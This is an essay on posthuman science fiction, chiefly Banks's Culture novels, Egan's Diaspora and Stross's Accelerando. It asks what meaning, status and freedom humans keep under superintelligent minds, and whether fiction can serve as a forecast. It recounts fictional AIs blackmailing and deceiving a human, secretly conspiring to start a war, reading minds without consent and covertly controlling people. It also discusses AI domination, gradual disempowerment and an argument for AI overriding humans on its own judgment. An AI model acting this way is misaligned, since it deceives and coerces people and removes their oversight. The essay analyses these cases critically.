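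Refusals may partly reflect attachment to the life people already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. In one version, about half did. If reality were all that mattered to them, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave. Reality evidently matters to many people, but they weigh it against their friends and habits.

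Nozick also imagined a result machine, which would produce in the real world any result that its user could have produced. The Minds offer something very close to this. Someone who still feels a loss after a Mind has cured every disease wanted some of the good in the world to be their own doing. They can't be complaining about illusions, because the cures are real. Their wish is human, but it doesn't entitle anyone to have patients left sick for them to cure, and it is much easier to satisfy by writing a song or growing a garden than by ending an epidemic.

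Living as software differs from living in Nozick's experience machine, because citizens of a polis meet other conscious people, keep or break promises to them, and prove theorems that are also true outside it. The staged adventures Yudkowsky's reader suggested are closer to the experience machine. The hero would make a real friend, but would get a false idea of their own courage because the rescue was staged.

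Real stakes matter, then, but they needn't be large or dangerous. Whether a friend feels let down is a real stake in any world with friends. Caroline, who took up dying for sport, looked for real stakes in pain. A world without serious danger would have less room for heroism, and someone who most wants to be a hero would lose by moving there. But keeping real emergencies going for that person's benefit would require someone else to be in trouble.

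### Discovery in *Diaspora*, family in *Accelerando*

Egan's citizens seldom worry about being useless, partly because no stronger mind sits beside them doing their work, and partly because they want most of all to understand things. Early in *Diaspora*, Yatima learns mathematics from an older citizen, Radiya, and finds that reading a theorem in the library isn't enough to understand it. A citizen has to connect an idea with so many others that it changes how they think, and nobody else can do that for them. The Transmuters have been everywhere long before Yatima and Paolo, but this hardly lessens the experience of getting there.

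This makes discovery a more durable source of meaning than good works, provided that people care about understanding rather than being first. A scientist who wants to be first would suffer badly in a galaxy of Minds. Egan suspects that humans can follow any idea given enough time, but if he is wrong, some discoveries would remain beyond even a scientist who only wants to understand.

Egan's citizens can also choose what to value by running an outlook. This could end the feeling of uselessness in a moment. Yudkowsky suggests the same remedy, but for new minds rather than existing ones. Someone born without the need to be needed has lost nothing, but a person who removes that need from their own mind gives up a reason for many of the things they used to do, such as looking after a sick friend. Inoshiro's case shows that the change can work as intended and still look like a disaster to everyone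 who knew the person before.

In *Accelerando*, people have serious purposes because they have to get away from the Vile Offspring. Amber doesn't wonder whether her campaign for a starship is only a hobby. The need to survive gives the refugees on Saturn something to do, which explains why a few readers find their lives more attractive than life in the Culture. But this would be a poor reason to want the Vile Offspring, since the refugees themselves would gladly give up some of their purpose for a safer planet.

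Stross's other source of meaning is the family, which keeps its value better when superior minds exist. Nobody needs Sirhan's histories or Manfred's inventions any more, but the two men are still grandson and grandfather, and no posthuman can take their place by being more capable. Likewise, when Pamela dies, nothing can replace her as Amber's mother.

Copying complicates this. The Amber who returns from the stars has the same claim to be Amber as the one who stayed, but she has no memories of bringing up Sirhan, so she can't simply take the other Amber's place in his life. Relatives are irreplaceable because of the history they share with the rest of the family. A backup made yesterday would have nearly all of that history, and for most purposes a family could carry on with it. Uploading therefore makes people easier to replace in the relationships where a better mind could not have replaced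 them, which is mostly good for those who would otherwise be grieving.

### Rank among people and rank below machines

Banks's remark that humans aboard the Culture's ships rank somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites" describes their standing with the Minds, not with one another. Meaning and status are easy to confuse, because people who complain that life has no point are sometimes complaining that nobody looks up to them.

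In *Look to Windward*, the Hub says that a person has at most about thirty separate thoughts a second, while a Mind has billions. At that rate, a person needs about a year to have a billion thoughts. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova, though pretending to listen shows politeness more than respect.

Such a low rank needn't mean bad treatment. The Hub tells Ziller that it will gladly die, if necessary, to protect the "fragile little bodies" in its care, because it once killed people in a war and knows how easy killing is. Looking after humans takes very little of a Mind's resources, so "parasites" is mainly a joke. "Pets" is closer, since people love their pets without needing them to be useful. Many people would still find it humiliating to be a pet, however devoted the owner. They would have to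 get used to it, or spend most of their time with other people and not think about it much.

Rank among people survives more easily. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but people still play in tournaments and admire the winners, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted. The computer didn't displace anyone in the human rankings. But the status that comes from being needed does disappear. People respect surgeons partly for saving lives, and once a Mind does all the surgery, a human who can still operate can be admired for skill but not for saving lives.

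People in the Culture still compete. Gurgeh is a celebrated game player. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks calls Special Circumstances, the secret service inside Contact, "the élite of the élite" in a society that hates elitism. Banks says a few megalomaniacs want their own starship as a status symbol, which most of their neighbours consider wasteful. Others leave the Culture for places that offer the rewards they want. For some, those rewards apparently include having inferiors, which a society of equals can't provide.

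One of Yudkowsky's readers thinks this makes widespread status impossible, since only a small fraction of any community can be famous in it. That is true of each ranking, but people can always start another one. Somebody who joined seventy clubs of a hundred members, with an average chance of being the best in each, would have about an even chance of being the best in at least one. Over a life of four hundred years, that means trying something new every five or six years. It wouldn't satisfy a person who wants to be the greatest composer in the galaxy, but very few people have ever had that kind of status.

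### The Referers, and what uploading would change

A few humans in the Culture do have an ability the Minds value. *Consider Phlebas* introduces Fal 'Ngeestra, a Referer, who can look at a confused situation and almost always say correctly what will happen next or why something happened. The Minds send her problems and take her answers seriously. She is one of perhaps thirty or forty such people among more than eighteen trillion.

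The Referers contradict Yudkowsky's claim that the Minds don't need humans, but their being needed does little for anyone else. If the gift is equally rare everywhere, the odds are about sixty to one against finding a Referer among the eight billion people on Earth. Other humans might take some pride in her, as people do when a compatriot wins a medal, and so feel useful through someone else. It is also hard to see why minds so much more powerful couldn't learn to do what she does. Banks makes little of the Referers after the first novel, and the later books are more believable without them.

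When the reader meets Fal, she is recovering from a climbing fall in which she broke a leg and, as the interviewer in Strange Horizons recalls, lay in pain for a day. Fal is one of the few people whose work the Minds depend on, yet she spends her free time doing what the Hub recommends to Ziller, who isn't needed at all. She evidently still wants to climb mountains even though she is needed, and being needed may not be what she would miss most.

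Uploading alone wouldn't let everybody else catch up with the Minds. Someone who plays chess badly will still play it badly at a thousand times the speed, although they will have more time to think about each move. To match a Mind, an upload would also have to think in ways that no human brain can. Yudkowsky finds it strange that the Culture's people never grow into Minds, and one reader suggests doing so at least on one's deathbed.

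Suppose someone does this gradually, over centuries, and remains recognisably the same person, much as a child does in growing up. They have closed the gap between themselves and the Minds but opened one between themselves and every friend who stayed behind. To those friends, they are now one more mind that does everything better. If the friends all grow at the same pace, they keep their old order, so the worst player in the club is still the worst, even though nobody outside the club can follow the game.

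The new Mind wouldn't necessarily have more to do, either. Julian Morrison, another of Yudkowsky's readers, thinks the Minds are hardly better off than the humans, since they spend their time driving starships and tinkering with other people's civilisations. Banks's answer is that for Minds, the desire to experience and understand largely replaces the need to feel useful. On that account, the Minds are content because of what they care about, not how clever they are. QiRia, for example, has a human-sized mind and is still listening. But a person who uploaded and became a thousand times more intelligent could be as unhappy as before if they still needed to feel useful.

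## Agency: who decides when the strongest minds are kind, absent or indifferent

Somebody in the Culture has to decide where to build the next Orbital and whether to go to war. Agency includes a say in common decisions like these, but it also covers two other powers: choosing one's own life, and being able to leave or resist. A society can give people much of one power and little of another. A hotel guest, for example, can choose how to spend the day and can check out at any time, but has no say in how the manager runs the hotel.

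### Votes without laws

According to Banks, anyone in the Culture may call a vote on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. When an issue concerns only part of a habitat, anyone it might reasonably affect can take part. If a parent mistreats a child, for example, the neighbours hold a small vote of this kind and can then supervise the child's upbringing with help from the local Mind.

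In the Culture, a Mind's vote counts for no more than a human's. The Culture therefore easily passes a test of political equality by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, which Pettit (2026) reports in *Domination and Subordination*. Under this test, two voters have equal influence if each has the same chance of deciding the result, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Kolodny admits that this is a very low standard and that even a country with rigged electoral districts could meet it. The test also ignores persuasion. A Hub can hold a separate conversation with everyone on its Orbital, so a Mind that wanted a particular result could probably persuade enough voters to get it.

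Machines also carry out what the voters decide. Humans take turns as liaison officers, who have little power to make decisions. Banks says the Culture follows fairly strictly the rule that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have. This restrains ambitious humans but not the Hub, which does the work. Passengers on a starship can vote on even less, because the ship is in effect the Mind's body.

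The Culture has no laws. It relies on manners and, for violent people, on slap-drones, which follow them and stop them from hurting anyone. In *Surface Detail*, Lededje is given one before she has hurt anybody, because she plainly means to go home and kill Veppers. No court has heard her case. She gets away from the drone only because a less scrupulous warship offers her passage. This informality suits people who get on with their neighbours, but someone who thinks the neighbours are wrong has no independent judge to turn to.

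The right to leave is more secure, though Contact watches those who use it. A would-be emperor can fly to a backward planet in a private ship with no AI aboard, but Contact can follow and prevent any harm. Conscious machines with personality problems may choose between redesign, a smaller role and supervised exile. Whole communities can leave too, as the minority that refused to fight the Idirans did. Many of that minority have stayed apart because the majority won't rule out using force in future.

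### How Contact recruits Gurgeh

*The Player of Games* shows how little these rights can protect a citizen who doesn't know what is happening. Gurgeh is famous and bored. During a match against a gifted girl, a bad-tempered drone called Mawhrin-Skel, apparently a reject from Special Circumstances, offers to help him cheat to get a rare kind of perfect win. He accepts, and the drone then threatens to publish the evidence unless he gets Special Circumstances to readmit it. When Contact invites him to play in the empire of Azad, he agrees to go and asks for the drone to be reinstated in return.

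On Azad, another drone, Flere-Imsaho, accompanies Gurgeh. It shows him how the empire treats its poor and what its rulers watch for entertainment, and he plays much harder afterwards. Before the last match, without telling him, it informs the emperor that the Culture will take over if Gurgeh wins. On the final page, we learn that Flere-Imsaho is the narrator and the same machine as Mawhrin-Skel, so the blackmailer had been working for Contact all along. As far as the novel shows, Gurgeh never finds out.

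Banks says that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, and nobody forces Gurgeh to go. But the blackmailer threatens his reputation, which is about the strongest pressure available in a society that punishes people mainly by thinking less of them. Gurgeh couldn't complain because he thought the blackmailer was a lone criminal, and other citizens couldn't vote on a plan they had never heard of.

Contact's best excuse is that the empire was very cruel and fell with far less killing than an invasion would have caused. An honest briefing might also have spoiled Gurgeh's play. These are good reasons for keeping some details from a volunteer, but they hardly justify blackmailing him into volunteering, particularly since a bored man who loved games might well have said yes.

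### The conspiracy in *Excession*

In *Excession*, some of the Minds deceive one another as well. A black sphere that seems older than the universe appears at the edge of Culture space, and an informal committee of Minds called the Interesting Times Gang takes charge of the response. Some of its members also want a war with the Affront, a species that torments its subject peoples, its own females and its younger males. They arrange for the Affront to steal mothballed Culture warships so that the Culture will have a reason to fight.

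The conspirators want the war because they can't bear what the Affront does to its victims, and the same compassion leads them to deceive the Culture and risk its citizens' lives. A referendum would have been little protection, since voters would have seen a real theft and concluded that war was justified.

Other Minds grow suspicious and investigate. The *Sleeper Service*, the ship that displays its stored passengers in famous scenes, has secretly built eighty thousand warships, and the fighting is soon over. No human uncovers or stops the plot. The main human character, Genar-Hofoen, makes a long journey largely because the *Sleeper Service* demands his presence in return for its help. It wants to reconcile him with Dajeil, the former lover who has paused her pregnancy for forty years.

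Another ship, the *Grey Area*, reads people's minds without permission. Nearly all the other Minds despise it and call it an obscene nickname, but they don't stop it. Even a citizen's private thoughts are safe mainly because most Minds find reading them disgusting.

### Is the Culture a dystopia?

Some readers conclude that the Culture is a dystopia whose inhabitants haven't noticed. They point out that its people have suspiciously similar values. Gurgeh is considered odd because he is competitive, and Special Circumstances has to recruit outsiders such as Zakalwe for its nastier work. On this reading, the Minds have used genes, education or propaganda to produce a population that never causes trouble.

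The birth rate is the best evidence for this. Most people might well follow the custom of having one child, but a single family that kept doubling its numbers every twenty-five years would outnumber the other thirty trillion people in about eleven hundred years. The Culture has lasted nine thousand years, so something must have stopped every such family. The gentlest explanation is that the Minds don't forbid anything but decline to build the extra homes, which would still give them a great deal of power over how people live.

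In his New Atlantis essay, the critic Alan Jacobs worries more about language. The Minds invented Marain, the Culture's common tongue, to shape how its speakers think. Gurgeh's personality shifts when he spends his days speaking the language of Azad, and he begins to play in a distinctively Culture style only after speaking Marain again for a while. Jacobs also notes that the Minds failed to foresee the Chelgrian civil war. He infers that they manage people who speak their language and use their drugs, but are much worse at predicting anyone else.

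Every language and school shapes people, so Marain is weaker evidence than it seems. Azad's language was changing Gurgeh too, and he had no neutral self for either language to corrupt. But somebody far cleverer than its speakers designed Marain, which gives them a reason to check what it does to them. They could do that by learning another language, as Gurgeh did.

Defenders of the Culture reply that people are free in their daily lives, where freedom matters most to them, that the Minds disagree too much to form a tyranny, and that anyone can leave. They can add that humans would have made the big decisions badly. With human generals, the Culture would probably have lost to the Idirans, and its people would have been much less free afterwards.

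I think the Culture's defenders are right that it isn't a dystopia, because its people live very well and most would choose it again. But the disagreements among Minds protect humans roughly as rivalry among great powers protects a small country, which may be safe for centuries but not through any strength of its own.

### Why a kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit, who helped revive the republican tradition in political philosophy, considers that dependence a loss of freedom in itself. The tradition goes back to Rome, where a slave with an indulgent owner might do as he pleased but was still a slave, because he needed the owner's continuing goodwill.

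In Pettit's account, someone interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Domination is the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not anyone uses it. An employer who could sack people for their political opinions dominates them even if he never does, since they speak freely only with his permission. People who discover years later that someone had such power over them were unfree at the time, even though they felt no different.

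To be free in this sense, people need enough security in their most important choices, such as where to live and whom to associate with, to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Pettit calls this the eyeball test. Passing it doesn't require protection against every slight.

Gurgeh isn't free even by a less demanding standard, because Contact actually interferes with him, by threat and deception. The other citizens are like the employees with a tolerant boss. They aren't afraid of the Minds, and many are quite rude to them, but the test is whether they have reason to be afraid. They have some, because Minds can start a war in secret or read a person's thoughts at a distance.

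*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence in general. Sparrow thinks people who worry about making AI friendly have missed the point, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". People can be governed and still be free because they can contest what their government does and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would live at its mercy however well it treated them.

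### Could the Minds stop being masters?

The Minds could dominate people less than they do. Pettit lists powers that a state must lose to avoid dominating its citizens. One is the power to stop them from leaving, which the Culture has largely given up. Another is the power to treat individuals however it likes, which published law and independent judges usually check. The Culture has neither, as Lededje finds out. A third is the power to make whatever general rules it likes, which citizens usually restrain by voting, going to court and protesting.

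Pettit adds a test for whether these restraints are good enough. If the government decides to build a prison behind people's houses, they should have good reason to think the decision was just tough luck, and would have been made even if no official had anything against them. A Culture citizen who loses an ordinary referendum can usually think that about the result. Gurgeh couldn't think it about his own case if he knew the truth, because Contact picked him out and set a trap for him.

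The Culture could publish its rules, let people appeal to a Mind that had no part in the original decision, and open Contact's secret files after a fixed time. These measures would have made the treatment of Gurgeh harder to hide and perhaps not worth attempting, but other Minds would have to enforce them. Pettit allows that social norms can sometimes replace law, if the fear of disgrace reliably keeps the strong from using their strength. That fear evidently isn't reliable among the Minds, since the *Grey Area* puts up with the disgrace and carries on.

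Sparrow thinks that a machine would leave people free only if it could not act against their interests, so its makers would have to build it so that it could never want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence, or that it would count as a real agent. It would also be dangerous, because its fixed idea of people's interests might be wrong and nobody could correct it. Culture Minds don't meet the condition, since their designers set only broad limits and some Minds turn out eccentric or worse.

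Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. Luck argues that if domination were always bad, nobody should want a perfectly good God to exist, since God could also interfere at will. Luck then imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could never act against human interests would allow this, while a better AI would step in. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible while still letting the right kind of agent stop them for the right reasons.

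The example shows that humans shouldn't always get their way, but not that anybody needs a master. A society can decide in advance, while it is thinking clearly, that its machines must stop it from committing massacres. A machine that enforced that rule would be acting under restraints people had chosen, like a police officer enforcing a law against murder. But Luck's AI decides for itself which reasons are right, and people have to hope it judges well.

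By Pettit's standard, then, the Minds could become much less like masters but could not stop being masters altogether. Somebody might reasonably accept this in exchange for peace, long life and a Mind's help. They would still be giving up some freedom, and Banks makes that easier to see than the Minds do.

### Who controls an upload's computer?

An upload is more exposed to interference than anyone with a body. Whoever controls the hardware can pause, copy, edit or delete the person, and can decide what they see and hear. Every kind of interference on Pettit's list becomes easy, and the victim may be unable to notice it. Even leaving requires help, because someone has to send the data and someone else has to run it.

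In Egan's *Diaspora*, nobody is in control. Domination needs an agent who knows it has the power to interfere, and the software that runs Konishi isn't conscious and doesn't want anything, so it can't dominate the citizens. The consent rule stops citizens from dominating one another, and because anyone can move to another polis, few common decisions bind people against their will. Of the societies in these novels, Konishi comes closest to Pettit's idea of a free society.

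Its freedom depends on the charter having no loopholes and on nobody outside being able to seize the hardware, which is why backups all over the solar system help. The charter never protected anyone outside, including the fleshers, who lived for centuries beside people who could have uploaded them by force.

The Macx family in *Accelerando* mistake their master, Aineko, for a pet. Aineko starts out as Manfred's robot cat, and he keeps upgrading it until it is far cleverer than he is. Stross described the cat as a disguise in the comments on *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, and it works well because nobody asks what a cat wants or thinks of limiting its power. By the last chapter, if one accepts Stross's account, Aineko is running the whole family as simulations and can do anything it likes with them.

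On Saturn the refugees hold elections, and Amber campaigns hard in one, but the city's executive is Aineko. This formally resembles the Culture, where citizens vote and a superintelligence carries out the result. The refugees' votes matter less because Aineko has purposes of its own that it doesn't share with them. It protects them for as long as it finds them useful or amusing, and they don't know which of those reasons applies.

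*Digital Domination* (2025) criticises algorithms already in use on republican grounds, because they can influence people who don't notice and can do little to control them. Technology company executives hold part of that power. Uploads should likewise ask who, human or machine, could change what they want without their finding out.

### When institutions no longer need people

The Minds look after humans because they like to, and Aineko does so for reasons it keeps to itself. Most human institutions have had a more dependable reason to look after people, since they couldn't function without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that advanced AI could end this dependence without any machine rebelling.

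People steer an economy or a state deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence both without trying, because both depend on their work. For over a century, about sixty per cent of national income in the United States has gone to pay for labour, so companies have had workers to please and customers with money. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police to come to work, and they might refuse to fire on a crowd.

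If machines do all this work better, firms and governments that keep humans in charge will fall behind those that don't. Wages shrink, so people have less power as customers. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies comes to resemble one that lives on oil, which can buy the loyalty of a few important groups and ignore everybody else. Machines can also watch for protests and stop them early. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because companies can spend their new wealth on changing laws and public opinion. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave its main idea in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Once they aren't needed, people might remain comfortable for a long time while losing their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy.

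I think this most resembles *Accelerando*. Stross's companies automate their legal work, then their thinking, and end up with no use for the people they were supposed to serve. This happens without any plot against humanity, and while most of those people are getting richer. The Culture is the opposite case. Its people have been unnecessary for thousands of years and have no more leverage than the subjects of an oil state, but they live splendidly because the Minds care about them. If the paper is right, a society whose people are going to lose their bargaining power needs something like the Minds' benevolence in place before they lose it.

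The most detailed published objection is a set of rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It argues that even if wages vanish, humans would still own the companies, and could have AIs invest for them and tax whatever the machines earned. Some people would lose influence, but only to other people. On this view, it is unclear why a few dozen heads of government and company bosses would let competition drag them into powerlessness when they had honest superintelligent advisers to warn them. If AIs reliably do what their owners want, the notes put the chance that everybody loses power at about a tenth of the chance that a few people end up with nearly all of it. They also argue that handing decisions to trustworthy machines could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

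This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is less comforting for the rest of humanity, who would depend on a few dozen owners instead of on machines. Owning something also doesn't guarantee control of it. Shareholders who can't follow what their company does may end up like a constitutional monarch, who signs every law without deciding any of them. In *Accelerando*, Manfred wants to make everyone rich before they become obsolete, but wealth doesn't protect people who can't understand the contracts.

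Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the opposite objection, that the paper treats people as too passive. In such scenarios, every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, quarrel and change course, and thinks that merely expecting very advanced AI could set off major conflict before it arrives. The same criticism fits *Accelerando*, where billions of people reject the new technology but seem never to form a movement that could bargain over it.

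The success of such a movement would depend heavily on when it started, because a strike works only if somebody needs the strikers. In the second decade of Stross's century, humans still do most of the thinking, and a general strike could have won them almost anything. By the fourth decade, machines do nearly all of it, and the companies might not have noticed a strike.

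## How much a novel can show about the future

A general strike in *Accelerando* would have worked in the second decade and failed in the fourth, but only because Stross chose those dates. He could have had the machines take over the thinking in two years or two hundred without making the story less consistent. Anyone who draws a real-world lesson from such a plot needs a reason to think the lesson doesn't depend on the author's choices.

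### Novels as thought experiments

Philosophers also reason about things that never happened, using thought experiments such as Nozick's experience machine, an imagined case that isolates one question. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that a novel can do the same at greater length. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* (Borstner and Todorović, 2025) sets out her argument. A laboratory experiment removes most of nature's complications so that one feature stands out, much as a swatch of cloth displays a pattern. A thought experiment does this in the imagination, by fixing some conditions and working out what follows. A novelist also selects and arranges circumstances, so Elgin sees no reason why a long imagined case can't teach something if a short one can.

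In the Culture novels, Banks assumes plenty, freedom and kind Minds, and then works out how people would live. His citizens enjoy themselves enormously and still accept death at four hundred, and nothing about them seems psychologically absurd. This shows that we can at least imagine people who love pleasure without clinging to life. It doesn't show that such a society could exist, because an author can keep a contradiction out of sight. For example, the custom of having one child works in the novels, but a single family that ignored it would eventually outnumber everyone else.

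A novel can also expose a hidden assumption. Many people assume that humans will be safe as long as they own the machines, and Stross imagines owners who can't understand the contracts their machines sign. Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Fiction*, discuss a similar case, the 1964 film *Fail Safe*, in which American bombers attack the Soviet Union by accident. The film's plot depends on getting the real safeguards wrong. If it had portrayed them correctly, viewers would have had reason to think accidental war more likely than they had supposed. Stross's mechanism is harder to check, because he never describes the algorithm behind Economics 2.0. His novel gives readers a good reason to ask whether owners could supervise such machines, but they have to look elsewhere for the answer.

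Gregory Currie, the philosopher who co-wrote that chapter, is sceptical about learning from fiction in general. In *Book Symposium*, he grants that novels sometimes give people reasonable beliefs, but thinks bigger claims for them need "better arguments, and better evidence". One of his objections to treating novels as thought experiments is that they contain too much. A philosopher's example is short and has no subplots, so readers have a fair idea of what they are reacting to, whereas a novel's reader may warm to an idea because a likeable character holds it. For instance, readers might trust Banks's Minds less if they weren't so funny.

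Borstner and Todorović, who reject Elgin's argument, support this objection with experiments. People's judgements about even very short moral cases change with details that shouldn't matter, such as the ethnicity of the person to be sacrificed. The way a case is framed affects professional philosophers too. A novel has far more of these details than a philosopher's example.

Kind (2022), in *Learning from Science Fiction*, replies to Currie that readers of this genre often learn from the detail. Andy Weir's novel *Project Hail Mary* has an alien called Rocky, whose species has no eyes and finds its way by sound and vibration. A writer could ask in one paragraph how such creatures would do science or reach space, but a reader needs most of the book to understand an answer. The same is true of Egan's long account of Yatima's birth in *Diaspora*.

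Kind is right that novels can help readers find out what an unfamiliar life would involve. Currie's objection is more serious when readers treat their reaction to a story as a judgment of its subject. Borstner and Todorović suggest extracting the bare case from the story and testing it separately, though they doubt this would save much of the claim that fiction can teach philosophy.

Readers can still learn something about themselves from a novel. A reader who hates the ending of *Friendship Is Optimal* could ask whether they would still object if the uploads kept human form, then if the AI had never pressured anyone, and then if it had spared the aliens. If the objection disappears with one of these changes, the reader has learned what it was about, but nothing about what a real AI would do.

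Stoner (2020), in *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, runs a more ambitious test of this kind on a short story by Eileen Gunn. Margaret, an office worker, buys a genetic treatment that gives her insect traits so she can get into management. The treatment works, and she bites off her boss's head. Stoner expects readers to think she would have been better off without it, even though she got what she wanted, because it made permanent an ambition that didn't suit her and that she might have outgrown. Most people are like Margaret in this respect. Psychologists have found that people of all ages think they changed a lot in the past but will change little in future. Stoner concludes that radical enhancement is probably a mistake for nearly everyone.

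The argument's great advantage is that it holds even if nobody ever sells insect treatments. Stoner thinks speculative fiction should help people examine their values but is a poor basis for policy on technologies that may never exist. The argument's conclusion is too broad, though, because a person who could undo an enhancement would remain free to outgrow the reason for buying it. The argument is much stronger against permanent changes, such as the outlook that left Inoshiro unable to regret adopting it.

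### Why a plot is not a forecast

Depicting a future in a novel doesn't make it more likely. Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) explains why a story can't be a forecast, however careful its author. A novelist has to choose one possibility instead of spreading probability over many, as a forecaster can. The characters may be ignorant, but the author can't write "I don't know" in place of the next event. Yudkowsky parodies a story written as a forecast, in which the hero's weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar.

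Each development a novelist adds makes the whole story less probable. If a plot depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. Yet a story with ten well-described developments usually feels more believable than a bare outline.

Readers also absorb things from stories without noticing. *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* (De Smedt and De Cruz, 2015) mentions an experiment in which people read stories containing made-up information and afterwards claimed they had already known it. De Smedt and De Cruz defend fiction and value how it immerses readers, because people who care about the characters take the consequences of an idea more seriously. But the same immersion may make readers less careful about what they come to believe.

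Comparing several novels doesn't solve the problem, because anyone could change the proportion that end in uploading by picking different books.

Yudkowsky worries even more about the questions that stories lead people to ask. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the hard part of working out which possible futures deserve attention. Asking whether it will be like the Culture or *Accelerando* would be just as misleading. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

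Yudkowsky once treated a fictional character as evidence about the future. In a discussion of whether links between brains and computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, an advanced but not very powerful character in a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç did not exist. The only real evidence was that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Likewise, the return to biological bodies in the Culture shows only that Banks found it plausible or useful for his stories.

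An author's judgement can still be useful on some subjects. Currie and colleagues cite Hilary Mantel's novels about the Tudor court. Readers can reasonably learn from the novels that Anne Boleyn was executed for treason, because historical novelists usually keep to the main events, but they can't rely on Mantel's guesses about Boleyn's character. By the same standard, a reader might trust Egan, who has a mathematics degree, on how computers work, but not on when anyone will upload.

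### What a story needs from its author

Stories need conflict, and the Culture has very little at home, so Banks sets most of the plots at its edges, among spies, mercenaries and hostile empires. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) describes the novels as the adventures of special agents in exceptional situations. That slightly oversimplifies them, since Ziller is a composer and Lededje an escaped slave, though neither is an ordinary Culture citizen. Even *Look to Windward*, which takes place mostly on an Orbital, gets much of its suspense from a Chelgrian who has come to destroy the Hub.

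These plots probably make the Culture look more violent and more exciting than it is, as the James Bond novels do for Britain. The books show relatively little of how its thirty trillion contented people spend their four-century lives, which is what readers who hope for such a future most need to know. *Accelerando* has a similar bias, because a story about a family needs survivors, even if the refuge they find is unlikely.

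Authors also have to write characters far cleverer than themselves, though they can cheat in some ways. Banks could spend a week on a reply that a Mind produces in a microsecond, and since he knew how the story would end, he could make its predictions as accurate as he liked. But he couldn't write a thought that no human could have, and he had nobody to borrow one from, as a novelist who plays chess badly can borrow a grandmaster's moves. The Minds therefore talk like witty, well-read people. When Banks needs them to fail for the sake of the plot, as in the Chelgrian civil war, they fail as a human government might.

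In *Accelerando*, Stross keeps the Vile Offspring mostly out of sight, which is more honest, but readers learn little about what such minds would want. In *Friendship Is Optimal*, Iceman can make the AI irresistible by writing characters who say yes to it, so the story can't show whether a real superintelligence could persuade almost everyone. If Egan is right that humans can follow any idea given enough time, a novelist could understand a Mind's thoughts but would still have to come up with them.

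Finally, readers need characters they can recognise. In 1998 Egan complained that some writers are so keen on characters readers can "relate to" that they pretend nothing important will change. But in Blackford's 2009 interview, he called himself "relatively conservative" about how minds will change. He said that present-day readers might well struggle to relate to future people's experience, but that there wasn't much point in writing a novel on that premise. Yatima's familiar way of thinking is therefore no evidence that uploads would keep thinking like humans, because a less familiar Yatima might have made the book unreadable.

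Some readers complain that backups spoil the suspense in Egan's fiction, since they can't worry about a character who is almost impossible to kill. Egan answered that they should "get over it", because people made of software would obviously make backups.

### The authors' own warnings

Banks opened his essay on the Culture by reminding readers that the Culture doesn't exist, and Egan told David Conyers in 2009, "I'm sure things won't work out the way anyone has written it." In the interview with Blackford, Egan criticised transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits through technology, for confusing science with "SF-grade ideas", which are attractive and don't obviously break the laws of physics or logic. That is enough for a novel, but Egan thought many transhumanists took it to mean that the ideas were practical and perhaps soon to be realised.

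One of them had emailed Egan to say it was criminal that every intelligent person wasn't working on uploading, because immortal software would have no serious problems. Egan called this naive. Even if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, he said, the upheaval could make an ordinary century's bloodshed look like "a walk in the park". He was equally scornful of people who felt sure that an AI would rewrite itself until it was practically omnipotent. AI was far weaker in 2009, and that prediction looks less fanciful now. But the distinction still holds, because the new evidence comes from real machines and no novel could have supplied it.

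Stross has complained about technologists more directly. Boucher and McAvan quote a 2023 piece in which he says that Silicon Valley's billionaires grew up on American science fiction and are now trying to make it come true. He thinks they have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map, and he repeats a well-known joke about a company that proudly builds the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

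### What AI leaders take from the Culture

Banks meant the Culture to be attractive, so the joke doesn't quite fit his admirers. People who want to live there haven't misread the books, though they may have left out the parts that make the society work.

Several technology executives admire the Culture. According to Boucher and McAvan, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called Banks "a huge personal favourite", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose *The Player of Games* for his book club. They also list Sam Altman of OpenAI as a declared reader, but the sources they describe are commentators who compare OpenAI's vision with the novels, rather than praise from Altman himself.

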